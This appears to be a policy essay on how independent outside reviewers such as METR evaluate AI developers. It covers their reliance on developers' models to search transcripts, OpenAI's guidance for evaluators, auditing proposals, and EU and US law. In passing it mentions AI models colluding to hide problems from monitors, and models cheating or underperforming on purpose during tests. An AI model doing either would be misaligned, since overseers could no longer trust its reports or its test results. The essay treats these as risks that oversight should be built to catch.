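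Access also doesn't make a result repeatable. Hugging Face, an AI company, is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Another group could not repeat three weeks of conversations in Anthropic's offices the way it could rerun a published test on a public model.

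### Whose tools the reviewers use

Closer access can make a reviewer more dependent on the developer's model. Suppose the six METR staff want to know whether Anthropic has overlooked a fifth break-in. Anthropic searched for the others by having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, far more than six people could read. METR would have to use a model too, and if the transcripts can't leave Anthropic's computers, the obvious choice is Claude. METR would decide what to look for, but it would find only what Claude can recognise.

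METR saw the danger in Anthropic's own work, and in March it advised the company to use several different language models for important reviews and to have people verify their judgements, so that one model's blind spot or collusion between models would do less damage. The same advice applies to METR. It has its own software for running tests, including Hawk, an open-source platform described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which a government unit also uses. This software only runs the assessed model and records what it does, so a person or a model still has to read the record.

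METR says it uses the free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, but does not name the models or the specific tasks. Cotra mentions that when METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. The existence of prompts suggests that a model did some of the analysis. An outside review should include the same short statement about the models it used that a developer's assessment should. METR already discloses its conflicts of interest to readers and could disclose its tools in the same way.

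Petri, the toolkit from Anthropic that the UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs used on Claude Opus 4.8, raises the same question about independence. The people running Petri choose which models act as auditor and judge, regardless of who maintains the code, and can write their own scenarios and scoring instructions.

An outside group could therefore use Petri with hardly any independence or with quite a lot. If it keeps the original instructions and has Claude models investigate and judge another Claude model, the people are independent, but the tool is still at step 3, a sibling of the assessed model. If it writes new scenarios and uses models from two unrelated companies, Anthropic's remaining contribution is mostly the underlying software. Readers can't tell which of these happened if the auditors report only that they used Petri.

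Reviewers inside a developer's offices could ask the company to let them search the transcripts with another developer's open-weight model, installed on the company's own hardware so that no transcript leaves the building. They could also test the company's model by planting known violations in the transcripts before it searches them, without telling the people who run the search. They would still depend on the developer to give them the full set of transcripts.

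### OpenAI's advice to its evaluators

OpenAI published its principles for outside testing in May. It wants each report to state what claim the test supports, because measuring the most a model can do requires a different set-up from comparing two models fairly. It also wants evaluators to report the software, tools and budget they used. They should check whether the model cheated, refused, had seen the answers before or did badly on purpose, and whether the test itself was broken.

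This is good advice, and much of it makes a lenient result harder to hide. For example, OpenAI says the report should call a model's score a lower bound if the score is still rising when the model reaches its token limit. But the principles deal mostly with measurement. They don't cover how outsiders should test for misalignment, who pays the evaluators, or whether evaluators may publish a result that OpenAI dislikes.

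OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its own programming agent. An OpenAI model is likely to perform better in Codex than in a minimal set-up, so a reviewer who refused to use Codex might underestimate what the model can do and reach a more lenient verdict than one who used it.

Running the assessed model inside OpenAI's Codex does not compromise a review, because the model has to run inside something. Using Codex to write the test software or grade the results is riskier. The UK's AI Security Institute built some of its software for testing GPT-5.5's safeguards with Codex. The test found a serious weakness, so using OpenAI's tool evidently did not shield OpenAI's model in that case. If the test had found nothing, readers would have had reason to ask whether one built with a different tool would have found a weakness.

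### Audits or investigations

METR has been wary of the word "audit". Some people had misunderstood its role, so it explained in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Cotra still thinks talk of auditing is premature. An auditor compares a company's claims with a standard, but she argues that AI developers' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify and that no settled standard exists. She would rather have outsiders act like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for evidence.

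*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, calls for outside bodies to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against standards. These auditors would have deep and secure access to confidential information. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

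The disagreement is smaller than it looks. METR made its discovery about the survey by checking Anthropic's answer of "none", a simple audit that required no theory of misalignment. Whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad aims is a scientific question, and an auditor with a checklist would have made little progress on it. Outsiders could start auditing the simple claims now, such as how many transcripts a monitor covers or whether a filter was running. Many of Anthropic's failures in 2026 were of this kind.

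At the highest level of assurance, auditors have to allow for deception by the company, so they can't rely on a model that the company trained, hosts and can update. They would need their own model, or at least one from somebody with no stake in the result.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside tests. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

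The code defines independence well. Evaluators must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and the developer must not control their conclusions. The code has no specific rule on the model that an evaluator uses to read the results, though a strict regulator might decide that a group which couldn't work without a developer's free tokens depends on that developer operationally. The code also concerns tests of the model, so a developer could comply without letting anyone review its written argument about risk.

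American states require less. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe how far they used third-party evaluators, but they can report that they used none. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to follow California's law closely, doesn't require an audit either. In 2024, California lawmakers passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate what developers disclose about outside reviewers, but not the tools those reviewers use.

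Congress has yet to settle the matter. The main proposal is the Frontier Act, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which became public in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the draft as stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would be better than nothing, given how much state law it would override. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the wording on state law. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the draft. That would let new groups start quickly, but it would also let a developer shop around for a lenient evaluator.

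Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, though a company could keep that pledge by hiring almost anyone.

A short rule could require reviewers to name every model that read, searched or graded evidence. Reviewers could use models from the developer under review to find problems, but could not rely on those models alone to conclude that there were none.

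### Cost, secrecy and people

Cost is the weakest objection to auditing the largest developers. METR's $71 million in new commitments, which has to pay for much more than reviews of Anthropic, is small compared with what such companies spend on training models. The developer also has to commit staff time, since METR's questions in March often took several rounds of messages to answer. Audits would be a greater burden for a small company, but California's law already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and an audit requirement could be limited in the same way.

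Secrecy is a more serious problem, because each outsider who learns how a developer trains its models could leak the information or be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In the other, a different group probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it regards both incidents as near misses.

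METR takes precautions against leaks. According to its description of its confidentiality rules (METR, 2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also sorts information into six levels of secrecy. Having reviewers use the developer's laptops reduces the risk further, because the files never have to leave the developer. But the developer then supplies the reviewers' computers as well as their evidence, and could in principle watch what they search for. Accountants working in their clients' offices have long faced the same drawback, although they bring their own laptops.

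Qualified independent auditors are also scarce. Very few people understand advanced models well enough to review them, and many who do have worked at an AI company, hope to work at one or have friends there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly for this reason. It quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

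METR would fail an accountant's test of independence in appearance. But excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might leave reviewers who wouldn't have thought to ask for the survey questions. It would be better to keep people with close ties off the relevant reviews, disclose looser ties, and add reviewers from elsewhere. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

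Accenture shows how hard it is to find an independent auditor. It has plenty of staff and long experience of examining other companies' records, and it probably has fewer social ties to AI researchers than METR does. But in 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. Under the SEC's rule on business relationships, an accounting firm with a joint venture like that could not audit its partner. A reader might reasonably worry more about Accenture's business relationship with Anthropic than about METR's social ties.

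### Reviewers who can be sent home

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges thinks the comparison is badly misleading because a bank can't send examiners away when it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave. He published this criticism in September, after Anthropic's chief executive had promised embedded evaluators but before the company gave up its veto. Giving up the veto answers only part of his complaint, because Anthropic can still end METR's access.

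METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, yet by October it had more access than ever, which suggests that Anthropic wanted more than praise. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all four reviews, and none of its sharp criticism gave Anthropic a reason to delay a model. METR may have been right each time. Its independence will face a much harder test if it has to report a high risk a week before a launch worth billions.

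A contract could make that test easier to pass. Anthropic could guarantee access for a fixed period, so that it couldn't end the arrangement during a dispute. It could agree to give public reasons if it did not renew, and METR could keep the right to publish its existing conclusions. Working for several developers also helps, because a reviewer can carry on if it loses one. METR tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2026, and spent three weeks testing each company's internal monitoring.

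Only a law could give reviewers the kind of access a bank examiner has, which the developer can't revoke. The EU comes closest to this for AI. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. METR already gives the Commission's AI Office technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI, so the same small group of experts might end up doing the reviews, but the developer would no longer decide whether they get access.
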